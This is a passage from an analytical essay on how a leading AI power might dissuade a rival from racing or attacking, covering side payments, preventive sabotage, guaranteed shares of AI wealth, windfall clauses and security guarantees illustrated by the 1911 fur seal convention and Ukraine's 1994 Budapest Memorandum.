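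The rival could also be less inclined to cheat if it fears AI itself. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks of hurrying outweigh the benefit of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that mounting risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A rival that fears these risks already has a reason to slow down, so it needs less money to stand aside.

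A rival could also keep to the deal and then demand more, since giving in once invites a second demand. Baliga and Sjöström show that this need not make payments fail. They use a 1996 model by Fearon in which one state demands land from another, and every piece of land makes its owner stronger. Both states can foresee further demands, but at each step the state that is giving way still prefers a small loss to a war.

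In a simple version of the model, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. If the discount factor is 0.9, holding all the land forever is worth 10, and a war would reduce the threatened state's payoff by 2, the other state gains two percentage points of the land each period. At that rate, it would go from half the land to all of it in 25 periods, without the two states ever fighting.

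War can return if a concession changes the balance abruptly. When one more piece of land would make the receiver suddenly much stronger, the other state may prefer to fight before handing it over. In an AI deal, money would normally add to the rival's strength little by little. A large shipment of advanced chips, or the leader's best model, might take the rival past such a threshold at once. (Sharing technology has advantages too, because it can leave the rival with the means to punish a broken promise.)

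Payment can also make the receiver more peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Beviá and Corchón in which a state that has received a transfer has more to lose in a war and less to win. A payment can therefore increase or reduce the danger of war, depending on whether it adds more to the receiver's strength or to its stake in peace.

In all these models, the leader knows what the rival would do if refused. If the leader does not know, even a rival that would never attack has reason to arm and make threats in the hope of being paid. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of bluffing, the threatened state sometimes refuses to pay when it thinks the threat is probably empty. Occasionally the threat is real, and war follows. Paying every time would avoid these wars, but it would also reward every bluff.

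### How likely a preventive attack is

A rival that doesn't trust promises of payment might attack the leader's AI programme before it succeeds, though analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. Katzke and Futerman think such an attack would be rational if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage. The rival might use cyber-attacks, conventional strikes or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, stopping short of full nuclear war and hoping that the leader would limit its response too.

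They allow three exceptions, in which a state could race without a serious risk of this kind of attack:

- Its rivals do not realise how important superintelligence is.
- It manages to keep its project secret, which they think the scale of the project would probably prevent.
- Its rivals believe they can still win the race themselves.

The last exception may well apply to China now. It also means that American measures to widen the gap could make an attack more tempting if they convinced Beijing that it could no longer catch up.

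*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, treats sabotage of rival AI projects as the default. It describes a ladder of attacks that starts with spying and ends with open hostilities. In between, agents could tamper with training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If hostilities broke out, data centres above ground would have no good defence against hypersonic missiles, and burying them would push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also expects states in a race to consider sabotage and military strikes.

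Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument into three claims: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it is willing to attack the American project to prevent this, and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. If any of these is false, the threat of sabotage does not stop the American project. The most dangerous combination would be the second claim being true and the third false, because China would attack and the United States would carry on.

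Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might arise. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of opinion and work by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

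Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack. A state could spoil a training run without starting a war, and the victim might not notice. One can therefore consistently believe that covert sabotage is likely and war is not. A side payment that prevented only open war would leave the leader exposed to sabotage, which is easier to carry out and more likely.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would go to war. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again rather than let its opponent become dominant,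 especially if the opponent's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

For now, the case that war is unlikely seems stronger. Fearon argues that a decisive advantage is too improbable to justify a preventive attack, since the attacker would be sure to face dangers just to avoid a speculative one. But a mistaken fear could still prompt an attack, as Karl Mueller warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The objection that a decisive advantage is science fiction will also become less convincing if AI keeps improving.

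Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader itself might attack. Powell's condition suggests one possible reason. Suppose the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning now but expects the rival to catch up next period, making the odds even. If war destroys 20 per cent of the value, fighting now is worth 7.6 to the leader, while the rival can credibly offer it only 6.4. Payments from the leader to the rival would not reduce this danger. The rival would have to convince the leader that it would not exploit its recovery.

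### How doubt lowers the price of reassurance

In Powell's model, the rival knows exactly how strong the leader will be. A real government would have to guess, and because it is unsure, it needs less reassurance. The leader only has to lower the rival's estimate of the danger to the point where an attack no longer looks worthwhile.

Patell and Guest model how much risk the rival will tolerate. Let *c* be what the rival would lose in a preventive conflict, and *V* what it would lose if the leader later destroyed its independence. Let *p* be the chance that a leader that means well today will have become aggressive by the time it is dominant, perhaps because of an election or because power has changed its aims. The rival holds back only if *pV* is no greater than *c*, so the highest risk it will tolerate is *c*/*V*.

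Suppose a preventive conflict would be a tenth as bad for the rival as subjection, so the rival will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of subjection. If the leader were certain to become dominant, the rival would have to be at least 90 per cent confident that the leader would leave it alone. Now suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that dominance is possible and, if it is, an even chance that this leader would achieve it. For any given level of trust, the risk of subjection is then a quarter of what it was, so 60 per cent confidence is enough.

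Sabotage is harder to prevent with a promise of payment when it would do the rival itself little harm. If sabotage would hurt the rival only a fiftieth as much as subjection would, the tolerable risk of subjection falls to 2 per cent, and the rival must be 92 per cent confident that the promise will be kept, even with the same doubts about dominance. If the sabotage worked only half the time, the rival would be less tempted and would need to be only 84 per cent confident.

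Sarah Kreps, in her volume with Brundage, Fearon and others, sees uncertainty as the main source of danger. She thinks a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are would invite miscalculation, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Doubt could certainly lead a government to imagine a threat that does not exist, but clear information will not reassure it if the threat is real. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

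The rival's doubts may not help the leader for long. If the leader's systems kept improving, the rival might come to see a 90 per cent chance that dominance was possible and a 90 per cent chance that the leader would achieve it. If it tolerated a 10 per cent risk, it would then need to be about 88 per cent confident of the leader's restraint, up from 60 per cent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two powers rely on mutual restraint and assurance during the transition. Such assurances would be easiest to give early, while the rival still doubts that it will need them.

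## Guaranteed shares of AI wealth

A share of the wealth from AI is the easiest to quantify of the assurances a leader could give early, and it may also be the cheapest. A rich person gains less from another million than a poor person does. If the same is true of countries, a guaranteed modest share of the wealth can be worth more to them than a gamble on getting all of it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, exactly one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

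On this scale (logarithms to base 10), 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. At even odds the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Each side should therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and an even split would give each 5,000.

If *p* is the leader's chance of winning, the leader should accept no less than 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, and the rival no less than 10<sup>4(1 − *p*)</sup>. The rest of the 10,000 units is surplus, which the two can divide as they like.

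| Odds (leader to rival) | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70 to 30 | 631 | 15.8 | 9,353 |
| 90 to 10 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95 to 5 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99 to 1 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a deal is still possible, but the rival's share could be anywhere from fewer than 2 units, which is less than it has today, to 3,690. An even split suits both sides until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent.

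The surplus shrinks as the two sides' chances of winning move apart, because such a deal is a kind of insurance and a side that is almost sure to win has little to insure against. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the leader's chance of winning multiplies its minimum share by ten. The rival's minimum falls by the same factor, but it is already so small that the drop adds little to the surplus.

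### How far the example depends on its assumptions

Most of the gain from a deal comes from assuming that value rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. If every unit were worth the same, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth about 5,000 for certain, which is what an even split provides. The two sides would then gain from agreeing only by avoiding the losses from fighting. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize, each side would need about 4,000 units to accept a deal, leaving about 2,000 to share.

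It is hard to say which description fits a government. Living standards probably rise roughly with the logarithm of resources, since a very rich country has already met its people's most urgent needs. But a government that wants to spread its political system as widely as possible may gain as much from the last unit of resources as from the first. Forethought makes a similar point about people with impartial moral aims, for whom twice the resources may do twice the good.

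The example also assumes extraordinary growth. If the winner took only the 20 units that the two countries control today, a leader with a 95 per cent chance would give up at most 14 per cent of them. With 10,000 units at stake, it would give up as much as 37 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might sustain growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, though he has an interest in high expectations. Even at 20 per cent, an economy would take about 38 years to grow a thousandfold.

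The amount each side would demand in a deal also depends on what the loser keeps. If the loser expected to keep 1,000 units instead of 1, each side would want about 3,160 units at even odds. So a state that everyone expects to be merciful if it wins has to offer its rival more for a deal, though the rival also has less reason to fear losing.

Bargaining in Fearon's model breaks down when both sides are sure of winning, but in this example they could still reach a deal if both were very overconfident. If each put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each would need 3,981 units, and an even split would give them at least that.

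The rival doesn't need to trust the leader completely. At even odds, it should accept a promise of 5,000 units even if it sees a 45 per cent chance that the leader will break the promise and leave it with 1 unit. That is still more trust than Powell's model allows when the leader gains by cheating and has nothing to fear from doing so. Forethought is more hopeful than not that new means of enforcement, some of them run by AI, could make such a deal hold.

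### Deals made early and offers made from strength

The odds will move as the race goes on, but neither side can predict which way, because a rational forecast already reflects any foreseeable change. Forethought shows that the expected surplus therefore falls over time. Suppose the odds are even today, and within a year one side will pull ahead to a 90 per cent chance of winning. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will fall to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead.

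A leader may still want to wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 80 per cent and is equally likely to fall to 65 or rise to 95 per cent, and that the two sides always divide the surplus equally. A deal today would give the leader about 5,790 units and the rival 4,210. Waiting is worth the same as a guaranteed 6,500 units to the leader and 2,980 to the rival. The rival can therefore prevent the delay by paying the leader to settle now. If the leader takes 6,800 units and the rival 3,200, both do better than they would by waiting.

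An early deal also has drawbacks, because governments would be dividing things whose value they do not yet understand. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers for shares of the national wealth that the Russian government gave all its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A country that bargained early could similarly give up its claim to future wealth for far too little.

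The best-known proposal for offering AI wealth to rivals would do so only after one side had gained the lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear advantage in AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

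In Forethought's example, this amounts to the offer in the bottom row of the table. A rival with a 1 per cent chance should settle for 1.1 units, so the leader gives up almost nothing to get its consent. Amodei envisions a far more generous offer, but the rival could not insist on it. A rival that sees the plan in advance also has a reason to race harder, or to sabotage the leader, before its odds fall that low.

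The offer poses another problem for China. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes it as a way to buy peace. On his reading, China would receive AI-enhanced goods and services only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Democracies would then use the same technology to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. Amodei also hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. The Chinese Communist Party would be accepting a payment that its backers expect to help end the Party's rule, and it is not obvious that any amount of wealth would make up for that.

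Amodei's later essays put more weight on containment. In January 2026 he opposed any sale of chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted democracies to outclass autocracies militarily and to use intelligence services to weaken them from within. He also warned that a balance of power could leave several autocracies free to repress their own people with AI, which is a reason to dislike an equal split even if it keeps the peace.

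By June 2026 Amodei was describing a coalition whose members would share chips and the economic benefits of AI with one another and deny the supply chain to outsiders. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would join, and the coalition would "contain and outcompete" any regime that stayed committed to repression. China could still join in principle, but it would now have to change how it governs at home, which is a much bigger demand than asking it to stop racing.

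### What the leader could hand over

Researchers have worked out several ways to share the benefits of AI across borders, mostly with poorer countries in mind. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add that sharing could make a race less intense by making it less harmful to lose. If a lagging state believes the promise to share, it may do better by cutting its own investment and taking the shared benefits than by staying in a risky contest.

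By Forethought's numbers, a winner who shares nothing ends up 10,000 times as rich as the loser, a gap of four tenfold steps on the logarithmic scale. If the winner had to give the loser 1,000 of its 10,000 units, the gap would shrink to slightly less than one step. Guaranteeing the loser a tenth would therefore remove about three quarters of what is at stake, even if the rival never promised to stop racing.

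Money is the simplest thing to share. Dennis and colleagues observe that a recipient can spend cash on AI or anything else, and so may value it more than goods or services that cost the same. A fixed annual transfer is also easy to check, but it would not keep pace with rapid growth.

Shares in AI companies would rise in value as the leader grew richer. Dennis and colleagues describe a scheme in which a public body, or a group of governments, buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. A rival that owned part of the leader's companies would also lose money by sabotaging them. But it would hold its shares under the leader's laws, and dividends would leave out much of the benefit if competition turned AI's gains into lower prices instead of profits.

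A windfall clause is a company's promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, designed it to work like an income tax, with brackets that depend on how large a company's profits are relative to the world's total output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
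|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when world output is 268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes 1 per cent of the profits in the second bracket, or 24 billion dollars, and 20 per cent of the 2.32 trillion in the third, or 464 billion. The total is about 488 billion dollars, just under a tenth of its profits.

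That is a large gift but a small share compared with Forethought's example. The clause would take about 44 per cent of a company's profits only once the company was earning half of the world's output. The money would go to humanity in general, and if it were divided equally, China's people would get roughly a sixth of it, or about 7 per cent of the company's profits. They would get it whether or not their government raced, so the clause could make losing less frightening but could not reward a promise to stop. To reward that promise, the leader would need a separate payment that it could withhold.

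The leader could also share access to its AI services, which would cost it much less than paying cash. The American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not offer them in China as of January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, so Washington would be offering something new. But the value of access depends on how much better the leader's models are than the rival's own. While Chinese developers are only several months behind, access gives China little reason to give up a national AI programme, though it could become much more valuable if the gap grew.

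Access is also easy to take away. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. A rival that had let its own AI industry shrink would be in that position.

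A leader can bargain only with benefits its rival would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that prices for using advanced models have been falling and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open ones. If most of AI's benefits spread through ordinary trade, a promise to share them is worth little. To make it worth more, the leader would have to withhold benefits that its companies would otherwise sell.

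All of these forms share benefits without sharing power. Sharing benefits roughly preserves the balance between the two sides, while sharing power strengthens the rival relative to the leader, for example by giving it a say in how the leader develops and uses its most advanced systems. The line is blurred because a very large income that the leader cannot revoke is itself a kind of power. A rival might accept benefits alone in return for minor concessions. They may not be enough to persuade it to abandon its own advanced AI, because if the leader then broke its promise, the rival would have neither the money nor the means to protest. Leaders are most willing to give payments they can cancel, but a rival that doesn't trust the leader will value those payments least.

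### Who owns the money

Most of the wealth from AI would belong to companies and their shareholders, and the cost to a government of buying a share depends heavily on when it buys. In January 2025 Corr put the value of Anthropic at up to 40 billion dollars, so a tenth of the company would have cost up to 4 billion. If a leading AI company were worth 1.75 trillion dollars, a tenth would cost 175 billion.

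A government that wanted to give away a tenth of it would need 175 billion dollars. The United States could afford this, since it spends several times as much on defence each year, but the gift would come to only about 125 dollars for each person in China. Anyone who expects AI to bring supremacy should think the shares are far too cheap, and a government that agreed could buy them and hand them over before the price rose. But a rival that doubted the forecast would see a modest payment for a very large concession.

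Companies could also promise to give away part of their future profits, but their managers owe a legal duty to the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a promise, which they call a windfall clause, is compatible with this duty in the United States, because courts defer to managers' judgement about gifts and assess the cost at the time of the promise. In their example, a company with a 1 per cent chance of windfall profits by 2060 would take on an expected cost of about 649 million dollars in 2019, compared with the roughly 414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when it was a small company. He eventually made more than 5.3 billion dollars from them before tax, but they were a reasonable payment when Facebook issued them.

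The argument gets weaker as success becomes more likely. If the same company had an even chance of windfall profits, the expected cost of its pledge would exceed 32 billion dollars, and shareholders would have a much better case against it. Investors who valued an AI company at over a trillion dollars would presumably already expect very large profits. Companies, like states, find it easiest to promise a share before they know they will win.

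OpenAI's history suggests that a company may abandon even an early promise to share its profits. It originally limited investors' returns, and anything above the limit would have gone to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues noted reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investment, and it did so in October 2025. They knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

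The remaining option is for a government to tax AI profits and send the proceeds abroad. It does not need shareholders to agree, but it has to persuade voters. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this in 2023. A transfer of a tenth of national income would be 14 times the target, and it would go to a rival instead of the world's poorest people.

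Governments also have other uses for AI wealth. A commentary from LawAI argues that sharing AI's economic gains with the whole world would serve American national security by giving developing countries an attractive alternative to Chinese-led programmes. Such spending might win the United States many friends, but it would be a way to compete with China rather than compensate it.

### Whether states want wealth or a lead

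The case for guaranteed shares assumes that a state cares about its absolute wealth rather than its wealth relative to its rival. Many scholars of international relations doubt this, arguing that states turn down deals that would enrich both sides if the other side would gain more. Dennis and colleagues note that American and Chinese leaders have both called global leadership in AI a national priority, a goal that a country in second place would not meet, however rich it became.

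Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) examines how much such concerns matter by giving states a mixture of the two aims. In a simple version, each state values its own units and subtracts some fraction *r* of its rival's. In the earlier case without the logarithm, war would destroy a fifth of 10,000 units. At even odds, fighting leaves each side with 4,000 units on average and an even split gives it 5,000, so peace is worth 1,000 more to each. With the subtraction, the gain becomes 1,000 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, the gain is 500. If *r* is 1, the gain is zero and no side payment can help, however wasteful the war, because any outcome that is better for one side is equally worse for the other.

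Snidal concluded that relative gains block cooperation mainly when only two states matter and they care about little besides relative gains. When there are many states, any two that cooperate both pull ahead of the rest, so caring about relative position can even favour a deal. The race for AI supremacy is closer to the two-state case, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. But neither government behaves as if *r* were 1, which would mean that it minded its rival's gains as much as it valued its own. Such a government would have had no reason to trade with its rival, yet the two countries have traded on a vast scale for decades.

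In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell asked why a state would mind its rival's gains. The states in his model want only their own wealth, but they can attack each other. If a state would lose little by fighting, it could turn an economic gain against its partner, so the partner refuses deals that would have made both richer. The same two states cooperate when they would lose too much in a war for it to be worth starting. Either side could convert its share of AI wealth into arms, so on Powell's account, how much a rival minds the other side's gains depends on whether it expects AI to make conquest easy.

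American policy towards China fits this account fairly well. Amodei recalls that policymakers twenty years ago believed free trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer. They could accept its growth as long as they did not expect it to become a military equal. Now that they do, Washington restricts advanced chip sales that would earn American companies a lot of money. A guaranteed share of wealth should therefore appeal most to a rival whose nuclear deterrent still protects it. A rival that expects to lose that protection will care more about what the leader could do to it than about the size of the payment.

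### The fur seal convention of 1911

States have previously accepted fixed shares in return for leaving a contest. In the late nineteenth century, the fur seal herds of the North Pacific were collapsing. Hunters killed the seals both on the islands where they bred and in the open sea. The United States, Russia and later Japan controlled the islands and could choose which animals to take there. Canadian and Japanese ships hunted at sea, where many of the seals they shot sank before the crew could reach them, and many were nursing mothers whose pups then starved.

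In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to ban their citizens from hunting seals at sea in the Pacific north of the 30th parallel. The United States and Russia each promised 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a small herd, promised 10 per cent of its skins to each of the other three. The United States also paid Great Britain and Japan 200,000 dollars each as an advance on their skins. The main American herd, which had shrunk to roughly 200,000 animals, grew to well over a million over the next three decades.

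The arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating too many fish. It had several features that an AI deal would need. The contest was wasteful, so ending it left more for everyone. The payments were percentages, so they rose as the herds recovered, and the advance gave Canada and Japan some income in the meantime.

No shift in power threatened the convention, because Japan and Great Britain kept their leverage over the United States after their ships stopped hunting seals. If the United States had withheld the skins it owed, Canadian and Japanese crews could have returned to the open sea the following season, and the larger herd would have made their hunting more profitable than before. By contrast, a state that gave up advanced AI for a share of the proceeds could within a few years fall too far behind to start again.

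## Security guarantees and political or territorial concessions

A rival too far behind to restart its AI programme would have to accept whatever the leading state chose to do next. Its government would probably worry more about survival than income. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) similarly wrote that state leaders tend to put the survival of the regime and the integrity of its territory above other goals. Money alone is unlikely to satisfy such a government, because it can spend the money only if it survives.

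China would most fear trampling, the use of a decisive advantage to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest suggest a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States commits itself never to trample another country, even if it acquires AI that makes this easy. The commitment is narrow, because the United States could keep it and still impose sanctions on China, win over China's allies or press China in a border dispute.

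Some Americans would object to giving an adversary any such promise. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would make it for its own benefit, to avoid a preventive war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

A security guarantee can be a promise not to attack, which requires only that the leading state hold back, or a promise to protect, which commits it to fight on another state's behalf. China would mainly fear the leading state itself, so it needs Washington to promise not to attack. No third state could defend China against a country with a decisive advantage. Japan, South Korea or Germany might want American protection against a hostile power with advanced AI, and might feel less need to build the most advanced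 systems themselves if they had it.

### Ukraine's bargain of 1994

The best-known test of a promise not to attack began in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts about 1,900 strategic warheads (for distant targets) and some 2,500 tactical ones (for the battlefield). The tactical warheads went to Russia in the first half of 1992. Before giving up the rest, Ukraine wanted assurances about its security, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of destroying missiles and bombers.

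Ukraine and Russia reached a deal on their own in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed an agreement in January 1994. It had three main material terms:

- Russia would send Ukraine fuel for its nuclear power stations, to make up for the uranium in the strategic warheads. In the first ten months it would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads.
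- The United States would give Ukraine at least 175 million dollars towards dismantling the weapons, or about 92,000 dollars for each strategic warhead. It also advanced Russia 60 million dollars so that work on the fuel could start.
- Russia would compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads too, by writing off gas debts it had little hope of collecting. The presidents put this in private letters, because other former Soviet states might have demanded the same.

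This part of the bargain worked. The warheads and the fuel moved at the same time, so each side could stop if the other did. The last warhead had left Ukraine by June 1, 1996.

Ukraine's security depended on a separate document, the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. Pifer explains that American officials were careful to say "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested a binding commitment like the one the United States gives its NATO allies. They did not want a treaty that the Senate would have to approve, and they objected strongly when Ukraine proposed one in July 1993. Most of what they offered repeated promises the United States had already made elsewhere.

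| What Russia, Britain and the United States promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| To respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022 |
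| Not to use economic pressure to control Ukraine's choices | Russia held up Ukrainian exports in August 2013, when Ukraine was preparing to sign a trade agreement with the European Union |
| To seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons | Russia has a veto in the Council, and used it to block resolutions on Ukraine in March 2014 and February 2022 |
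| Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine | Russia has made nuclear threats but has not used the weapons |
| To consult if questions arose about these commitments | Ukraine called for talks in March 2014, and Russia stayed away |

Only the fourth promise comes close to protection, and it requires no more than asking the Security Council for help. Britain and the United States kept their word, since neither attacked Ukraine. They later sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but the memorandum did not require them to.

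Russia's promise lasted 19 years. Russia and the United States reaffirmed the assurances in 2009, and Pifer judged the whole process a success in 2011 (Polskie Radio, 2025). A rival could therefore watch the leader in AI keep its word for many years and still not know what the leader would do once its aims or opportunities changed.

Governments that want to escape such a promise can usually find an excuse. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin argued that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. Neville Chamberlain made a similar argument in March 1939, when Germany occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia. Britain had offered to guarantee the country's new borders less than six months earlier, but Chamberlain told Parliament that the state no longer existed.

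Ukraine may not have given up a working deterrent. American officials understood that a missile launch needed orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, though they thought Ukraine might be able to get around this. Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads, but the Russians had removed the warheads' firing devices. Many of the weapons were nearing the end of their service life, and keeping them would have cost more than Ukraine could easily afford. Ukraine mostly gave up the chance to build a deterrent of its own, and a state that promised to leave the AI race would be giving up something similar.

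Many Ukrainians now regret giving up their country's nuclear weapons. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in a Yale journal, about 30 per cent wanted to keep the weapons in 1994, but by December 2024, 73 per cent wanted to restore them. Any government that Washington asks to give up advanced AI will know this history. Patell and Guest note that the United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A new declaration about AI would add little if, like the Budapest Memorandum, it mostly repeated existing promises.

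### Whether protection keeps states from arming

Promises to protect have a better record. Researchers have mostly studied whether a state with a nuclear-armed protector is less likely to seek its own nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) compared many countries statistically and did a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduced the likelihood that a state would explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

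Earlier studies had disagreed about this. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, their introduction to the journal issue in which the study appeared, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) credit Bleek and Lorber with using better data and working out why the earlier results conflicted.

Dan Reiter was more sceptical. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he compared alliances, troops stationed in the protected country, and nuclear weapons stationed there. He found strong evidence that stationing nuclear weapons in a state makes it less inclined to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that troops do.

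Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found almost the opposite when they studied deterrence. They reported on an LSE blog (2014) that public alliances with nuclear powers deter attackers better than nuclear weapons stationed abroad. The two results are compatible because attackers and allies judge promises differently. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, thought that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. A leader in AI would be trying to reassure other states, which on Healey's reckoning is much harder than deterring them.

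The wording of a promise also seems to matter. In a 2014 draft, Neil Narang found that states whose alliances with a nuclear power were more precise and institutionalised spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue a nuclear weapon. The Budapest Memorandum was vague about what its signatories would do if one of them broke it, and no permanent institution backed it.

These comparisons are all observational. Governments tend to protect states that are in danger, and such states have the most reason to want nuclear weapons, so a simple comparison could understate the effect of protection. It could also overstate the effect if governments prefer to protect states that have already decided against nuclear weapons.

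Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, examines three exceptions, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all took some steps towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War while they had American guarantees. Doubts about the guarantee were one cause in South Korea, which began a secret weapons programme soon after the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops in 1971. Those doubts have returned, and CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) reports that allies in Asia and Europe are debating their own nuclear programmes much more intensely.

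A security guarantee can backfire even when an ally fully believes it. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that an ally may build up its own forces because it fears that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war. The same could happen if a state leading in AI offered to defend its allies with AI systems that they could neither inspect nor control.

On balance, the evidence suggests that firm protection would persuade some American allies to do without their own most advanced AI. We can infer much less from it about China. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have decided that the bomb is essential to their security. China is one of the very powerful states, which have generally relied on their own weapons.

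### Recognition, votes and spheres of influence

A leader could also offer its rival higher international standing. Recognition, meaning formal acceptance of a government or its claims, would require the leader to give up the least. In 1979 the United States recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, broke off official relations with Taiwan and gave notice that it would end their defence treaty. Within months, Congress took back part of the concession by passing a law that provides for arms sales to Taiwan. The recognition has lasted for 47 years, but China has been growing stronger for most of that time, so this is little evidence of what a much weaker China could expect.

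Voting rights in international institutions can outlast the power that earned them. Britain and France still hold the Security Council vetoes they received in 1945, although several other countries have since overtaken them in wealth or population. The two countries keep their vetoes because no one can amend the UN Charter without their consent.

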